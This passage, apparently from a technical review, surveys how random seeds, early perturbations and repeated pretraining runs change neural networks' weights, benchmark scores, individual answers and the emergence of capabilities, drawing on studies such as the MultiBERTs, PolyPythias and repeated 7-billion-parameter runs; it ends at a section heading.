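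- the straight-line distance between the two sets of weights;
- the loss barrier on the training data;
- the barrier after permutation alignment;
- the similarity of the activity in the last hidden block, expressed as an angle from 0 (the same) to π/2 (unrelated).

At the start of training, altering one weight was enough to create a barrier, even though the change was well below the noise from ordinary hardware arithmetic. This sensitivity faded quickly, and changes of the same size made 0.5% of the way through training, at about step 125, left much smaller barriers. Halfway through, only changes of about 10% of the starting scale left any barrier. The direction of the change hardly mattered at the start, but it did later, when networks tolerated random noise better than batch changes.

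Permutation alignment did not lower the barriers. Kwok and colleagues take this as a sign that the copies had learned different functions, although they can't rule out that their algorithm missed a better alignment. Earlier and larger changes also produced less similar activity, which supports their reading.

The comparison with chaos in physics is imperfect. In a simple chaotic system, a small gap ε grows exponentially, as ε·e^(λt), where t is time and λ is a constant. In these experiments, neither the distance between the weights nor the barrier grew exponentially, and Kwok and colleagues have no explanation for the growth they saw.

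A longer warm-up (the initial period in which the learning rate rises) made the networks less sensitive. So did using a wider network with fewer layers, which fits the theory that wide networks agree more. Even together, these choices did not remove the barrier for changes made at the start of training. Adam, the type of optimizer used to train most language models, made training more sensitive. The effects of batch size and weight decay (a steady pull of the weights towards zero) are unclear because the paper's main text and appendix give opposite conclusions for both.

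An earlier experiment seems to conflict with the idea of a short chaotic phase. Summers and Dinneen trained networks identically for the first 50 of 500 passes through the data and only then let the randomness differ. The final accuracies varied nearly as much as if the randomness had differed from the start. A likely explanation is that the early phase determines which basin a run ends in, while later noise affects individual answers within it. If so, a forecaster who knows the basin early in training still can't predict every answer.

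Language models can go through sensitive periods that don't show in the loss. *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training* (2026) reports the effects of adding perturbations of size 10⁻⁵ to saved checkpoints and then training briefly from there. A perturbation at step 2,000 changed 28 of 200 answers on PIQA, a two-choice test of everyday physical reasoning. Accuracy stayed at 56.0%, so 14 answers must have changed from wrong to right and 14 from right to wrong. A perturbation at step 4,000 changed no answers. Guessing would score 50% on this test, so the model probably had little preference between the options on many of these questions. Sensitivity varied sevenfold over training while the loss fell smoothly, and it was concentrated in short windows across seeds and model sizes.

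### Starting from a trained network

Fine-tuning means training an already trained network further on a new task. One might expect it to be stable because the chaotic phase is over, and Kwok and colleagues found that it was for a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, and then fine-tuned on CIFAR-10. When fine-tuning started from the final checkpoint, changes of up to 1% of the starting scale left no measurable barrier between the two copies. Their weights still ended about 40 units apart, and this distance stayed nearly the same across a thousandfold range of change sizes. Two runs can therefore end in the same basin even when their weights are far apart.

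In language models, by contrast, longer pretraining could reduce stability. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned models from MultiBERT, a set of retrained BERT models, on five language tasks, starting from checkpoints saved after 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps of pretraining. On two of the tasks, the 2-million-step checkpoint produced the largest barriers. On one of those two, judging whether a passage answers a question, it also reached the highest accuracy after fine-tuning, 91% against 84% for the earliest checkpoint. They found that longer pretraining could also reduce stability when they fine-tuned OLMo-1B, an open language model with about a billion parameters, on school mathematics problems.

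The difference may not be specific to language. An image-classifying transformer that had received an extra round of training had barriers about ten times as large as those of a model of the same size without it. Kwok and colleagues suggest that long pretraining may make weights brittle, but they didn't test this. Each fine-tuning result also averages only two runs.

### Why accuracy varies so little

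Two runs can disagree on hundreds of test images and still get nearly the same score. Jordan explains this by showing that errors on different images are almost independent across runs. He trained a CIFAR-10 classifier 60,000 times and recorded, for each test image i, the share of runs εᵢ that got it wrong. If errors are independent, the variance of accuracy on n images is

(1/n²) Σᵢ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ).

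Images that every run gets right, or every run gets wrong, add nothing to the standard deviation predicted by the formula. The predicted value was 0.145 percentage points, and the observed value was 0.149. In a check on one pair of images, 36.2% of runs got the first right and 60.7% got the second right. If the two results were independent, 21.97% of runs would get both right, and the observed share was 21.83%.

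On 10,000 test images, a standard deviation of 0.145 percentage points is 14.5 images, so the sum in the formula is 14.5², or about 210. One run will be right and the other wrong on about twice that many images, or 420. Either run is equally likely to be the one that is right on each of these images, so the gains and losses mostly cancel, and the total scores typically differ by only about 20 images.

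A seed's high score is therefore mostly luck. Jordan split the test images into two halves and picked the quarter of runs that did best on the first half. On the second half, these runs were only 0.02 percentage points better than average. He estimates that on an unlimited supply of similar images, accuracy would vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.033 points.

Jordan also derived a formula that estimates the spread for two-class tasks without repeated runs. It assumes that the runs are collectively well calibrated, so that among images that 30 to 40% of runs label "cat", for example, 30 to 40% are cats. If true accuracy also barely varies between runs, the variance of the test score is approximately the error rate divided by twice the number of test images. A classifier with a 10% error rate on 1,000 test images should therefore have a standard deviation of about 0.7 percentage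 points between seeds. Across 511 two-class tasks made from CIFAR-10, the formula's predictions closely fitted the observed spread (R² = 0.996).

The account does not hold when training is short or unstable. Jordan estimates that the standard deviation of true accuracy between runs is 0.52 percentage points after four passes through the data. When he fine-tuned the larger version of BERT on a small dataset, the standard deviation was 2.08 points, about ten times that of the smaller version.

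Accuracy varies more between runs on unfamiliar kinds of image. Jordan trained 1,000 networks on ImageNet and estimated how much their true accuracy varied. The standard deviation was 0.034 percentage points on ordinary test images and 0.071 on a newly collected set meant to match them. On three sets of a different kind it was between 0.18 and 0.26, with the largest value for sketches. These differences between models are still small, but testing on more images would not average them away.

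Ordinary test accuracy explained less than 1% of the variation between networks on any of the unfamiliar sets. Networks that did well on sketches did somewhat better on another set containing many sketch-like images (R² = 0.14), but no better on a set of photographed objects. The seed therefore seems to affect specific ways a network generalizes more than its overall quality. Jordan could not explain why the variance rises on unfamiliar inputs, and his results don't show how large the variance might be when two quite different rules fit the training data equally well.

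### Starting weights against data order

Earlier studies disagreed about which source of randomness matters more. Jordan cites two that found a larger effect from the starting weights and one that found a larger effect from data order. His own results suggest that the question has no clear answer for well-trained image classifiers. After 64 passes, varying only the starting weights gave a standard deviation of 0.158 points, and varying everything gave 0.160.

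Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020), in *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, fine-tuned BERT with every combination of 25 sets of starting weights and 25 data orders on each of three small datasets, and 15 of each on a larger one, for 2,100 runs in total. Only the new final layer, about 0.0006% of the model, had random starting weights. On a paraphrase task, the standard deviation of scores was 0.061 overall, 0.058 among runs with the same starting weights and 0.059 among runs with the same data order. Fixing only the starting weights or only the data order hardly reduced the spread, and results on the other tasks were similar.

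Dodge and colleagues also report that some seeds were consistently better than others. Their statistical test exaggerates the difference because it compares seeds chosen for having the best and worst results. After a standard correction for the number of possible pairs, the result holds for starting weights on the paraphrase task and for data order on the largest dataset, but not for the other cases.

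Few pretraining experiments separate the effects of starting weights and data order, and those that do are recent. *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining* (2026) reports that the loss curves of two runs of a 124-million-parameter model differed by 0.011 on average when only the starting weights varied, and by 0.016 when only the data order varied. These are training losses, so some of the second gap may reflect easier or harder batches arriving at different times. In *Physics of Language Models* (2025), the benchmark scores of 1.3-billion-parameter models trained on 100 billion tokens still varied substantially when only the starting weights changed.

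*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) reports that starting weights and data order changed accuracy on unfamiliar inputs by similar amounts, while neither affected accuracy on inputs like the training data.

The PolyPythias family includes 160-million-parameter models intended to separate the effects of starting weights and data order. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) used these models and found that data order had a somewhat larger effect than starting weights on how different kinds of text contributed to learning. But *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports that, in the original release, the models that were supposed to differ only in their starting weights actually had the same starting weights and data order as the standard Pythia model. Comparisons that rely on them therefore don't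 measure the effect of starting weights. Some other, unidentified difference separated these runs from the standard one, and by the end of training their weights were about as far from the standard model's as those of models trained on a different data order.

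## Repeated pretraining of the same language model

Most of the perturbation experiments used image classifiers, which take little enough compute to train thousands of times. Repeating the full pretraining of a language model takes far more, and only a few groups have done it. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) trained 25 versions of BERT, each taking about four and a half days on 16 of Google's TPU chips. In the same year, researchers at Stanford released ten runs of GPT-2. In *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained ten models with the 7-billion-parameter design of Meta's Llama 2, each on 210 billion tokens. The PolyPythias followed in 2025. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), mostly at the Allen Institute for AI, trained a 1-billion-parameter model 20 times.

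| Suite | Parameters | Runs | Checkpoints per run | What varied | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiBERTs | 110 million | 25 | 28 extra for five runs, otherwise only the last | starting weights and data order | yes |
| Stanford GPT-2 | 124 and 355 million | 10 in total | 600 | random seed | yes |
| PolyPythias | 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million | 10 at each size | 154 | starting weights and data order | yes |
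| Allen Institute | 1 billion | 20 | about 160 | starting weights in ten, data order in ten | yes |
| Llama-2-7B design | 7 billion | 10 | 21 | starting weights only | no |

### Similar scores, different answers

Van der Wal and colleagues tested the 50 Pythia runs on eight benchmarks. Models of every size did no better than guessing on four of them, so the useful evidence comes from the other four. These are ARC-Easy and SciQ (both sets of school science questions), PIQA, and LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage. On these four, runs of the same size reached similar final accuracy, with two exceptions.

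To compare individual answers, they used Cohen's kappa,

κ = (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the share of questions on which two runs choose the same option, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement and a κ of 0 means no more than chance. If there are four options and the runs choose each equally often, pₑ is 0.25, so κ = 0.5 means that they choose the same option on 62.5% of questions.

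On the two sets of science questions, agreement between each run and the seed 0 run peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000. It then fell to about 0.5 by around step 10,000 and stayed there until training ended at step 143,000. Accuracy was still low at the peak, and van der Wal and colleagues suspect that the runs had all started with the same wrong default answers, so the early agreement probably doesn't reflect shared knowledge.

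Two runs can have nearly equal scores with a κ of only 0.5. Suppose both answer the same 1,000 of 2,000 four-option questions correctly and choose independently at random on the rest. Each scores about 62.5%, and they choose the same option on about 62.5% of questions, so κ is about 0.5. They choose different options on about 750 questions, but the number of correct random choices in each run has a standard deviation of only about 14, so their scores would typically differ by about one percentage point. The differences mostly cancel in the total score, as Jordan found in image classifiers. Real models don't choose at random, but when a model gives two options nearly equal probability, a small difference between runs can change which one it chooses.

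In this example, κ equals the share of questions that both runs have learned to answer, so agreement would rise as models improve. A κ of 0.5 among models of up to 410 million parameters is therefore weak evidence of how closely two much stronger models would agree.

Van der Wal and colleagues also compared the answers at each run's checkpoints with that run's final answers. This agreement, which Hebbar and Hubinger call consistency over time, was about 0.5 between steps 1,000 and 10,000, then rose until the end of training. Agreement with other seeds, which they call consistency between runs, stayed flat. Each run was settling on its own answers, so late in training a run's own checkpoints predict its final answers better than another finished run does.

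The 25 BERT models disagreed more on unfamiliar inputs, as the image classifiers did. Sellam and colleagues fine-tuned each model five times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. On ordinary test pairs, models with different pretraining seeds gave the same label 90.1% of the time, compared with 93.6% for models that differed only in fine-tuning. On pairs where the two sentences share many words but the second doesn't follow from the first, agreement fell to 81.9% across pretraining seeds and 88.3% among models with the same seed. Accuracy on these pairs varied by nearly 20 percentage points depending on the pretraining seed, so fine-tuning a single pretrained model repeatedly would have missed much of the variation.

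Social biases also varied with the pretraining seed. Sellam and colleagues measured the correlation between a model's reading of pronouns and gender stereotypes about occupations. Across seeds, the correlation averaged 0.45, with a standard deviation of 0.11. Variation from fine-tuning alone would have given a standard deviation of about 0.05.

Results like these are a problem for the thousands of papers that studied the single BERT model Google released. That model scored higher than all 25 repeats on one paraphrase task and lower than all of them on a reading comprehension test, though differences in the training setup may explain part of this. To draw conclusions about a training recipe from a handful of runs, Sellam and colleagues recommend repeatedly sampling both seeds and test questions at random, with replacement, and recalculating the average score each time. The spread of these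 averages reflects the uncertainty from both the seeds and the questions.

Runs that give different answers can still contain much the same information internally. Van der Wal and colleagues trained probes, simple classifiers that predict a property of the text from a model's internal activity, for seven properties, including part of speech, sentiment and topic. They penalized complex probes so that a probe couldn't succeed just by memorizing. Probe scores began to improve around step 1,000 and had mostly levelled off by step 10,000, with similar results across seeds.

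They also report an average correlation of 0.99 between the score curves of different model sizes. This is limited evidence of similarity, because any two curves that rise and then flatten at similar times will be highly correlated. Since each model gets its own probe, the results show that every run contains the same information, but not that the same directions or units encode it.

### Two runs that went wrong

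The two exceptions were seeds 3 and 4 at 410 million parameters. Van der Wal and colleagues flagged any run whose final accuracy on a benchmark was more than two standard deviations from the mean for its size, and only these two of the 50 runs met this criterion. Both had loss spikes (sudden jumps in the training loss) and sudden drops in benchmark performance. Seed 4's fitted average score was 2.8 standard deviations below the mean, and seed 3's was 0.6 below.

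Two failures are too few to show that larger models are more likely to fail. If failures were unrelated to size, two of them would still occur at the same size 18% of the time (9/49). Two failures in ten runs are also compatible with a true failure rate from about 3% to 56%.

Van der Wal and colleagues looked for signs of training problems in the weights. They summarized each checkpoint by statistics such as the average size and variance of the weights, then fitted a hidden Markov model, a statistical method that assigns each checkpoint to one of a few underlying states. When the model had five states, ordinary runs passed through the states in order. At 160 million parameters the timing was very regular, with the second transition at step 18,000, give or take 800 steps. At 410 million the timing varied by more than 20,000 steps, even without the two failed runs.

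The failed runs entered the middle state too early, skipped the next one, and later returned to the starting state. They departed from the usual sequence long before their benchmark scores fell, which suggests that a developer might be able to detect a bad run in time to stop it.

The evidence for early detection is weak, however. The time each 410-million-parameter run spent in each state accounted for 99% of the variance in final accuracy. But the regression had four free predictors and only ten runs, so it would account for about 44% by chance, and one run, seed 4, was responsible for most of the variance. Assigning the states with a hidden Markov model fitted to 31-, 70- or 160-million-parameter runs worked almost as well, though that regression has the same weakness. More importantly, the predictions were unreliable unless they used at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps, which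 leaves little lead time.

### Agreement can fall while the loss improves

Benchmark answers record only a model's top choice. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the full probability distributions that Pythia runs give for the next token. If one run gives token s the probability P(s) and another gives it Q(s), the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between them is

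KL(P‖Q) = Σₛ P(s) log[P(s)/Q(s)].

It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. For example, if one run splits its probability 90% to 10% between two words and the other splits it evenly, the divergence from the first to the second is 0.37 (using natural logarithms). Fehlauer and colleagues define convergence as the negative of the expected divergence:

convergence = −E[KL(P‖Q)],

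where the average is over pairs of seeds and over contexts. Zero means that the runs make identical predictions, and a more negative number means that they differ more.

They chose this measure because correlations between runs can mislead. Two untrained models make almost the same predictions because both give every token nearly equal probability, but their tiny random deviations from equal probability are uncorrelated. Two models can also rank all tokens identically and have a correlation near 1, even though one is much more confident than the other.

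Convergence went through four phases:

1. Until about step 16, or 34 million tokens, the runs gave all tokens nearly equal probability, and convergence hardly changed.
2. From step 16 to step 256, convergence rose sharply. The runs were learning how common each token is and predicting from those frequencies, almost regardless of the context.
3. From step 256 to step 2,000, convergence fell sharply. The runs had begun to use context, but did so in different ways.
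4. After about step 2,000, or 4 billion tokens, convergence slowly rose again in the larger models.

The loss fell throughout, including in the third phase, so the runs were getting better at predicting the text while becoming less alike. For example, two runs that predict from word frequencies alone might both give the correct next word, "river", a probability of 0.1%. Later, both might give "river" 30%, but one gives "lake" 40% and the other gives "road" 40%. Both predictions have improved, but they differ much more than before.

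In the fourth phase, runs of larger models reconverged faster, while runs of the smallest hardly reconverged and finished about as far apart as they had started. Fehlauer and colleagues conclude that a model may need to reach a certain size before repeated runs learn a stable distribution. The largest models they tested had only 410 million parameters, so the trend may not continue at the scale of current systems. They also suggest that induction heads may help stabilize training, but the only evidence is that these heads form around the time the phase begins.

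The recovery was uneven across words. Predictions converged well for frequent words and for function words such as "the", "of" and "she". For nouns, verbs and adjectives, they diverged more in the third phase and remained further apart at the end. On rare tokens, the finished models differed more than untrained ones. Rare words are often content words, but a regression that included both frequency and part of speech supported an effect of each. This fits the idea that runs differ most in what they have had the fewest chances to learn, which the quantization model also implies.

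These results don't quite match those for κ, which stayed flat after step 10,000 instead of recovering. Two distributions can become more alike without any change in which answer is most likely, so the two measures need not move together. They were also calculated on different material, κ on science questions and convergence on general text.

Fehlauer and colleagues found broadly the same four phases when they tested the Pythia models on choosing between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. The BERT repeats also diverged and then slowly reconverged, although there are no checkpoints from before step 20,000 to show the first two phases. But the main analysis used only five of the ten seeds at each size and 4,662 tokens of English text. The five seeds included seed 3, one of the two failed runs at 410 million parameters, which may have made that size look less convergent than it usually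 is. The learning rate was also still warming up during the first three phases, so their timing may partly reflect the training schedule.

### Variation in benchmark scores at 7 billion parameters

The ten runs by Madaan and colleagues give the best evidence on how much a larger model's benchmark scores vary between seeds. In this selection from their results, the mean is for the finished models, and the standard deviation between seeds is averaged over all 21 checkpoints.

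| Benchmark | Questions | Mean score (%) | Standard deviation between seeds (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 10,042 | 70.1 | 0.21 |
| PIQA (physical reasoning) | 1,838 | 76.9 | 0.41 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11,313 | 42.7 | 0.45 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder science questions) | 1,165 | 39.7 | 0.80 |
| COPA (cause and effect) | 100 | 78.8 | 2.15 |
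| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 1,319 | 4.1 | 0.41 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 164 | 11.9 | 1.11 |

Most of these differences are small in absolute terms, and the largest are on the benchmarks with the fewest questions. But on mathematics and programming, where the models were still weak, the standard deviation was about a tenth of the average score. A developer who compared two training recipes on GSM8K with one run each could easily mistake random variation for an improvement.

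The choice of questions affects benchmark scores more than the seed does. On ARC-Challenge, the standard error from using 1,165 questions was about 1.4 points, nearly twice the standard deviation between seeds. All ten runs answered the same questions, so an unusually hard set would lower all their scores.

Here too, runs with similar scores can differ on many individual answers. If errors on different questions are nearly independent across runs, as Jordan found for images, a standard deviation of 0.80 points on ARC-Challenge implies that one run is right and the other wrong on about 15% of the questions. Madaan and colleagues didn't report how often runs agreed on individual answers, but another of their results supports the assumption of independence. When they cut HellaSwag to a published selection of 100 questions, about a hundredth of the original number, the standard deviation rose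 from 0.21 to 2.06 points, close to the tenfold increase expected with independent errors.

They found two changes that reduced the noise. One was to score the probability a model gives to an answer instead of marking its choice right or wrong. On ARC-Challenge, this raised the ratio of the mean score to the standard deviation between seeds from 46 to 382, and on HumanEval from 7 to 124. But a high ratio doesn't guarantee a useful test. The ratio was 348 on the standard version of MMLU, a broad knowledge test on which the models were still guessing. Heineman and colleagues use a better criterion, the spread of scores among different models divided by the noise. They also found continuous scores more reliable than right-or-wrong marking.

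The other change was to the format of MMLU. In the standard version, the model sees four lettered options and answers with a letter. In the cloze version, it isn't shown the options, and the evaluator checks which option's text the model rates as the most probable continuation of the question. After 210 billion tokens, the models averaged 25.9% on the standard version, where guessing gives 25%, and 37.5% on the cloze version. The standard deviation between seeds fell from 0.57 to 0.22 points with the cloze version. The models had evidently learned some of the material before they could answer in the standard format.

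Madaan and colleagues also trained a single 13-billion-parameter model for longer, and its score on the standard version jumped at about 800 billion tokens. The ten repeated runs ended long before that point, so they can't show whether the jump would come at the same time for every seed. All ten models also saw the same data in the same order, so the variation between them comes only from their starting weights.

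### Other repeated runs above a billion parameters

Researchers have published few studies of repeated pretraining above 1 billion parameters, even in 2025 and 2026, and those studies mostly concern benchmark averages. Heineman and colleagues used their 20 runs to look for a substitute for repeated training that takes less compute. They measured how much each benchmark score varied with the starting weights and with data order, and compared this with how much it fluctuated between the last few checkpoints of a single run. Benchmarks that fluctuated more within a run also varied more between runs, with an R² of 0.82 for starting weights and 0.86 for data order.

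A developer who can train a model only once can therefore use that run's checkpoints to get a rough idea of which scores are noisy. This works for scores that vary around a typical value. It would not reveal an ability that the model lacks but would have acquired with a different seed, because the ability would be missing from every checkpoint.

*Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) includes a smaller set of repeats at 3 billion parameters. The experiment tested whether a model benefits from training on an artificial language of matched brackets before ordinary text. Without this extra stage, the three seeds had average benchmark scores of 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5. The extra stage added 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points. The paper links this consistency to large batches, which make the gradient less noisy.

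The same runs were much less consistent on BLiMP, a test of grammar. Scores without the extra stage differed by 1.6 points between seeds, and the effect of the extra stage ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points. With only one seed, the researchers could have concluded that bracket training either slightly harms a model's grammar or helps it.

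## Capabilities that appear in some runs and not in others

Ten or twenty runs are too few to show clearly whether runs cluster around one typical score or split into two groups, one with a capability and one without it. Showing this takes hundreds of runs at each model size, so most of the evidence comes from small models on artificial tasks.

### Hundreds of runs on addition and counting

In *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers from scratch on addition, with 200 seeds at each model size, and on counting, with 250. Both tasks test whether a model can handle longer sequences than it saw in training. A later version of the paper appeared at the machine learning conference ICML as *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2026).

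In the addition task, the model writes its answer from the last digit to the first, as people do when adding by hand, and each digit is labeled with its position. For 34 + 28, the model should write 2 and then 6. Training problems had up to 35 digits and test problems had 40. In the counting task, the model is given two numbers, such as 5 and 9, and must write 5, 6, 7, 8, 9. Training sequences had up to 30 numbers and test sequences had 60. In both tasks, an answer with any wrong token scored zero.

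Zhao and colleagues made the models larger by adding either layers or attention heads in each layer. The smallest models all failed at 40-digit addition. Once models had three layers, or two heads per layer, the runs split into two clusters, one with very low accuracy and one with high accuracy. As models grew further, more runs landed in the high-accuracy cluster.

The most common score, or mode, jumped at the size where successful runs first outnumbered failed ones, while the mean rose more smoothly. Zhao and colleagues also tracked the share of successful runs, defined as those with accuracy above 20%, and the average accuracy of those runs. Both rose gradually, even at the size where the mode jumped, except in the step from two layers to three.

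To examine that exception, they measured the Wasserstein-2 distance between the distribution of scores at each size and the distribution at the largest size. When two sizes have the same number of runs, one can calculate this distance by sorting the scores at each size, pairing them in order, and taking the root mean square of the gaps. The distance fell sharply when models reached three layers or two heads, and changed more slowly after that.

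Two separate changes seem to occur as model size increases. Success first becomes possible, quite suddenly, at what Zhao and colleagues call the minimum capacity for the task. At some larger size, success becomes more likely than failure, and a researcher who trains one model per size will probably notice only this second change. The minimum capacity may also depend on how long training lasts. In addition, finding no successes in 200 runs does not rule out a success probability of up to 1.5%.

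On counting, models with one layer were nearly perfect at the lengths they had trained on, but all of them failed at length 60. Adding layers helped in much the same way as on addition. Adding heads reduced the share of successful runs over a range of widths before the share recovered, even though the average accuracy of the successful runs kept rising over that range. Someone looking only at the mean across all runs would have concluded that wider models were simply worse.

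In an earlier workshop paper with the same title, Zhao, Saphra and Kakade (2024) proposed that depth affects the chance of success while width improves the successful runs. The counting results don't fit this proposal, because width also affected the chance of success in them.

### How a gradual change can look like a threshold

Suppose the probability that a training run produces a capability rises from 0.3 at one model size to 0.7 at the next, and a researcher trains one model at each size, with independent seeds. The smaller model fails and the larger one succeeds 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7), so the researcher sees a jump. The smaller model succeeds and the larger one fails 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3), which looks like a capability that gets worse with scale. In the remaining 42% of cases, both succeed or both fail, and size seems to make no difference.

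If 30% of runs succeed at a smaller model size and 70% at a larger one, and successful runs score 90% while failed ones score 2%, the mean score rises from 28% to 64%, although no run scores near either number. The most common score goes from 2% to 90%. One run at each size would show that same jump 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7). With a true threshold, where every run fails at the smaller size and every run succeeds at the larger, each pair of runs would show it. A jump in one pair is therefore only about twice as likely under a true threshold as under this gradual change. With ten runs at each size, the gradual change would produce ten failures followed by ten successes only 0.08% of the time (0.7²⁰).

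Longer series can be just as misleading. If the success probability is 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 at five sizes, 57% of series with one run per size will show a single clean step from failure to success, at a size that depends on chance.

Zhao and colleagues found examples of this in their counting models. They used the same seed numbers at every model size and drew one scaling curve per seed. The curve for seed 93 showed a sudden breakthrough, while the curve for seed 205 was nearly straight. The same seed number produces unrelated starting weights at different sizes, so the points on each curve are independent draws. These two curves were the most extreme of the 250, so they don't show what usually happens.

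### Could the scoring rule create the two clusters?

All-or-nothing scoring can make gradual improvement look like a jump, as one side argues in the long dispute about emergence across scale. It might also make one cluster of runs look like two. If errors on different digits are independent, a model that gets 95% of digits right gets a whole 40-digit answer right 13% of the time, and one that gets 99.5% of digits right does so 82% of the time. Runs with fairly similar accuracy per digit could then look like failures and successes.

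Zhao and colleagues tested this with a measure that has no cutoff. For each test sequence, they found the correct token to which the model gave the lowest probability, and recorded the loss on that token. They then averaged over sequences:

error = average over x of maxᵢ [−log P(xᵢ | earlier tokens)],

where xᵢ is the i-th token of the correct sequence x. This maximum token loss changes only slightly when the model's probabilities change slightly, whether or not the correct token is the model's first choice.

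They took the largest loss in each sequence because one badly predicted digit is enough to make the answer wrong, and averaging over all the tokens would hide it. If a model gives 39 of the correct digits a probability of 99% and the other one a probability of 1%, its average loss is only 0.12, but its maximum token loss is 4.6.

If the cutoff had created the two clusters, they should have merged under this measure. On addition they stayed clearly separate, so the clusters there are not just a product of exact-match scoring. The evidence on counting is weaker because the failed runs were more spread out. In the clearest case, models with two layers, about a quarter of runs failed, and these formed a broad hump in the tail of the distribution.

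### Multiple-choice questions in a pretrained model

Repeating this with language models trained from scratch would take far too much compute, so Zhao and colleagues started with Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models and replaced the weights of the last attention layer and the output head with new random values. They then continued training the whole model on mixtures of news text and practice questions for MMLU, the broad multiple-choice test on which the repeated 7-billion-parameter runs still scored at chance level. They did this 20 times for each mixture.

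| Model | Share of MMLU questions in training data | Result over 20 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 5% | most runs near 0% |
| 0.5 billion | 10% | two clusters, one failing and one at or above 25% |
| 0.5 billion | over 20% | all runs above 25% |
| 1.5 billion | 10% | all runs above 25% |

Guessing gives 25%, so a score near 0% means the model isn't answering with one of the four letters. The clusters differ mainly in whether a run learned the answer format, although some runs in the better cluster also used knowledge to pick the right option. When Zhao and colleagues measured loss instead of accuracy, the distribution still had several peaks, and it separated some low-scoring groups that accuracy had merged.

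This is the closest their experiments come to ordinary language models, but all 20 runs had the same pretrained lower layers, so they shared the same knowledge and most of the same machinery from the start. The original 0.5-billion-parameter model scored 39.5% on MMLU, and the new training didn't fully restore that ability. The experiment therefore shows that relearning how to use existing knowledge can depend on the seed. Zhao and colleagues didn't test whether pretraining from scratch would also produce two clusters, but they say they hope others will.

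Zhao and colleagues trained each size until its validation results settled, so the larger models made five passes through their data and the smaller ones made two. Some of the larger models' reliability could therefore come from the extra training rather than their size. Also, 20 successes out of 20 put the success probability at 86% or more, so occasional failures are still possible.

### Two rules that fit the same sentences

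Runs can also differ in which of two rules they learn. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, trained small transformers to turn statements into questions. For the statement "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move," the correct rule moves the main auxiliary verb to the front, which gives "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" This rule is hierarchical because it depends on the structure of the sentence. A model might instead learn a linear rule, which moves whichever auxiliary comes first and gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?"

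The hierarchical rule and the linear rule gave the same answer on every question in the training data. Qin and colleagues trained 50 models on each dataset, each with a different random seed, and every model answered new questions of the kind seen in training perfectly. They then tested the models on questions where the rules disagree, so a model that always uses the hierarchical rule scores 100% and one that always uses the linear rule scores 0%.

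The models also practised copying statements, and the choice of statements strongly affected which rule they learned. Some statements were centre-embedded, with a clause between the subject and its verb, like the one about the unicorn. Others had the extra clause at the end, as in "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait." Without centre-embedded statements, none of the 50 seeds produced a model that learned the hierarchical rule. When all the statements were centre-embedded, the models strongly favoured that rule. With certain mixtures, such as one where 10% of the statements had the clause at the end, some seeds led to one rule and some to the other.

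In many runs on mixed data, accuracy on the unfamiliar questions never stopped swinging up and down, even while training loss and accuracy on familiar questions stayed steady. Qin and colleagues measured this instability by saving a checkpoint every 2,000 steps and averaging the absolute change in accuracy between consecutive checkpoints. Every run that was stable by this measure ended close to 0% or 100% accuracy on the unfamiliar questions. The unstable runs ended in between, so the two clusters are clear only when those runs are excluded.

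This is a problem for the idea of a success probability, because if a run's accuracy is still swinging, whether it has the capability depends on when training stops. A forecaster would need to predict which of three outcomes occurs (one rule, the other, or neither), and a single checkpoint can't reliably distinguish them.

The number of different sentence structures in the copied statements also affected the results. With fewer than five, training was stable, but the models used the hierarchical rule only for structures they had seen. With 5 to 20, many runs were unstable, and with 50 or more, the models reliably learned the general rule. So a developer may be able to predict from the data how much the seed will matter, even without being able to predict the outcome of a particular run. The evidence comes from artificial sentences with a vocabulary of 72 tokens, and Qin and colleagues warn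 that it may not carry over to larger models that learn many tasks at once.

### When capabilities appear in the Pythia runs

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for the same kind of randomness in models pretrained on ordinary text. They used the PolyPythias, whose checkpoints let them estimate when each run acquired a capability.

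One of their tests gives the model a string of numbers, then the same string without its last number, which the model has to supply. They counted the capability as present if the correct number was the model's top prediction at the end of training. To find when it appeared, they tested a checkpoint in the middle of the run, then one in the middle of the half where the change must have occurred, and so on. This works only if a run never loses the capability after gaining it, which they report was true in practice. For most of training the checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, so a change there can be dated only to within 1,000 steps.

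All ten runs at 160 million parameters and all ten at 410 million learned to complete the string, but some runs at smaller sizes never did. The capability appeared at different training steps in runs of the same size, but earlier on average in larger models. *Why Language Model Capabilities Emerge Randomly* (2026), a plain-language account, reports that in one 410-million-parameter run, the probability of the correct number stayed close to zero for most of training and then quickly rose to about 0.6. Probability is a continuous measure, so the jump isn't a result of counting only top predictions.

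Similar patterns appeared on three other tasks. The first was repeating a word from earlier in the text, which is what induction heads do, and even small models learned this early. The second was continuing a numbered list. The third was working out who receives something: after "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a bag to", the next word should be "Mary". In most runs, models about the size of the smallest GPT-2 still could not do the third task.

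### Patching in an attention pattern

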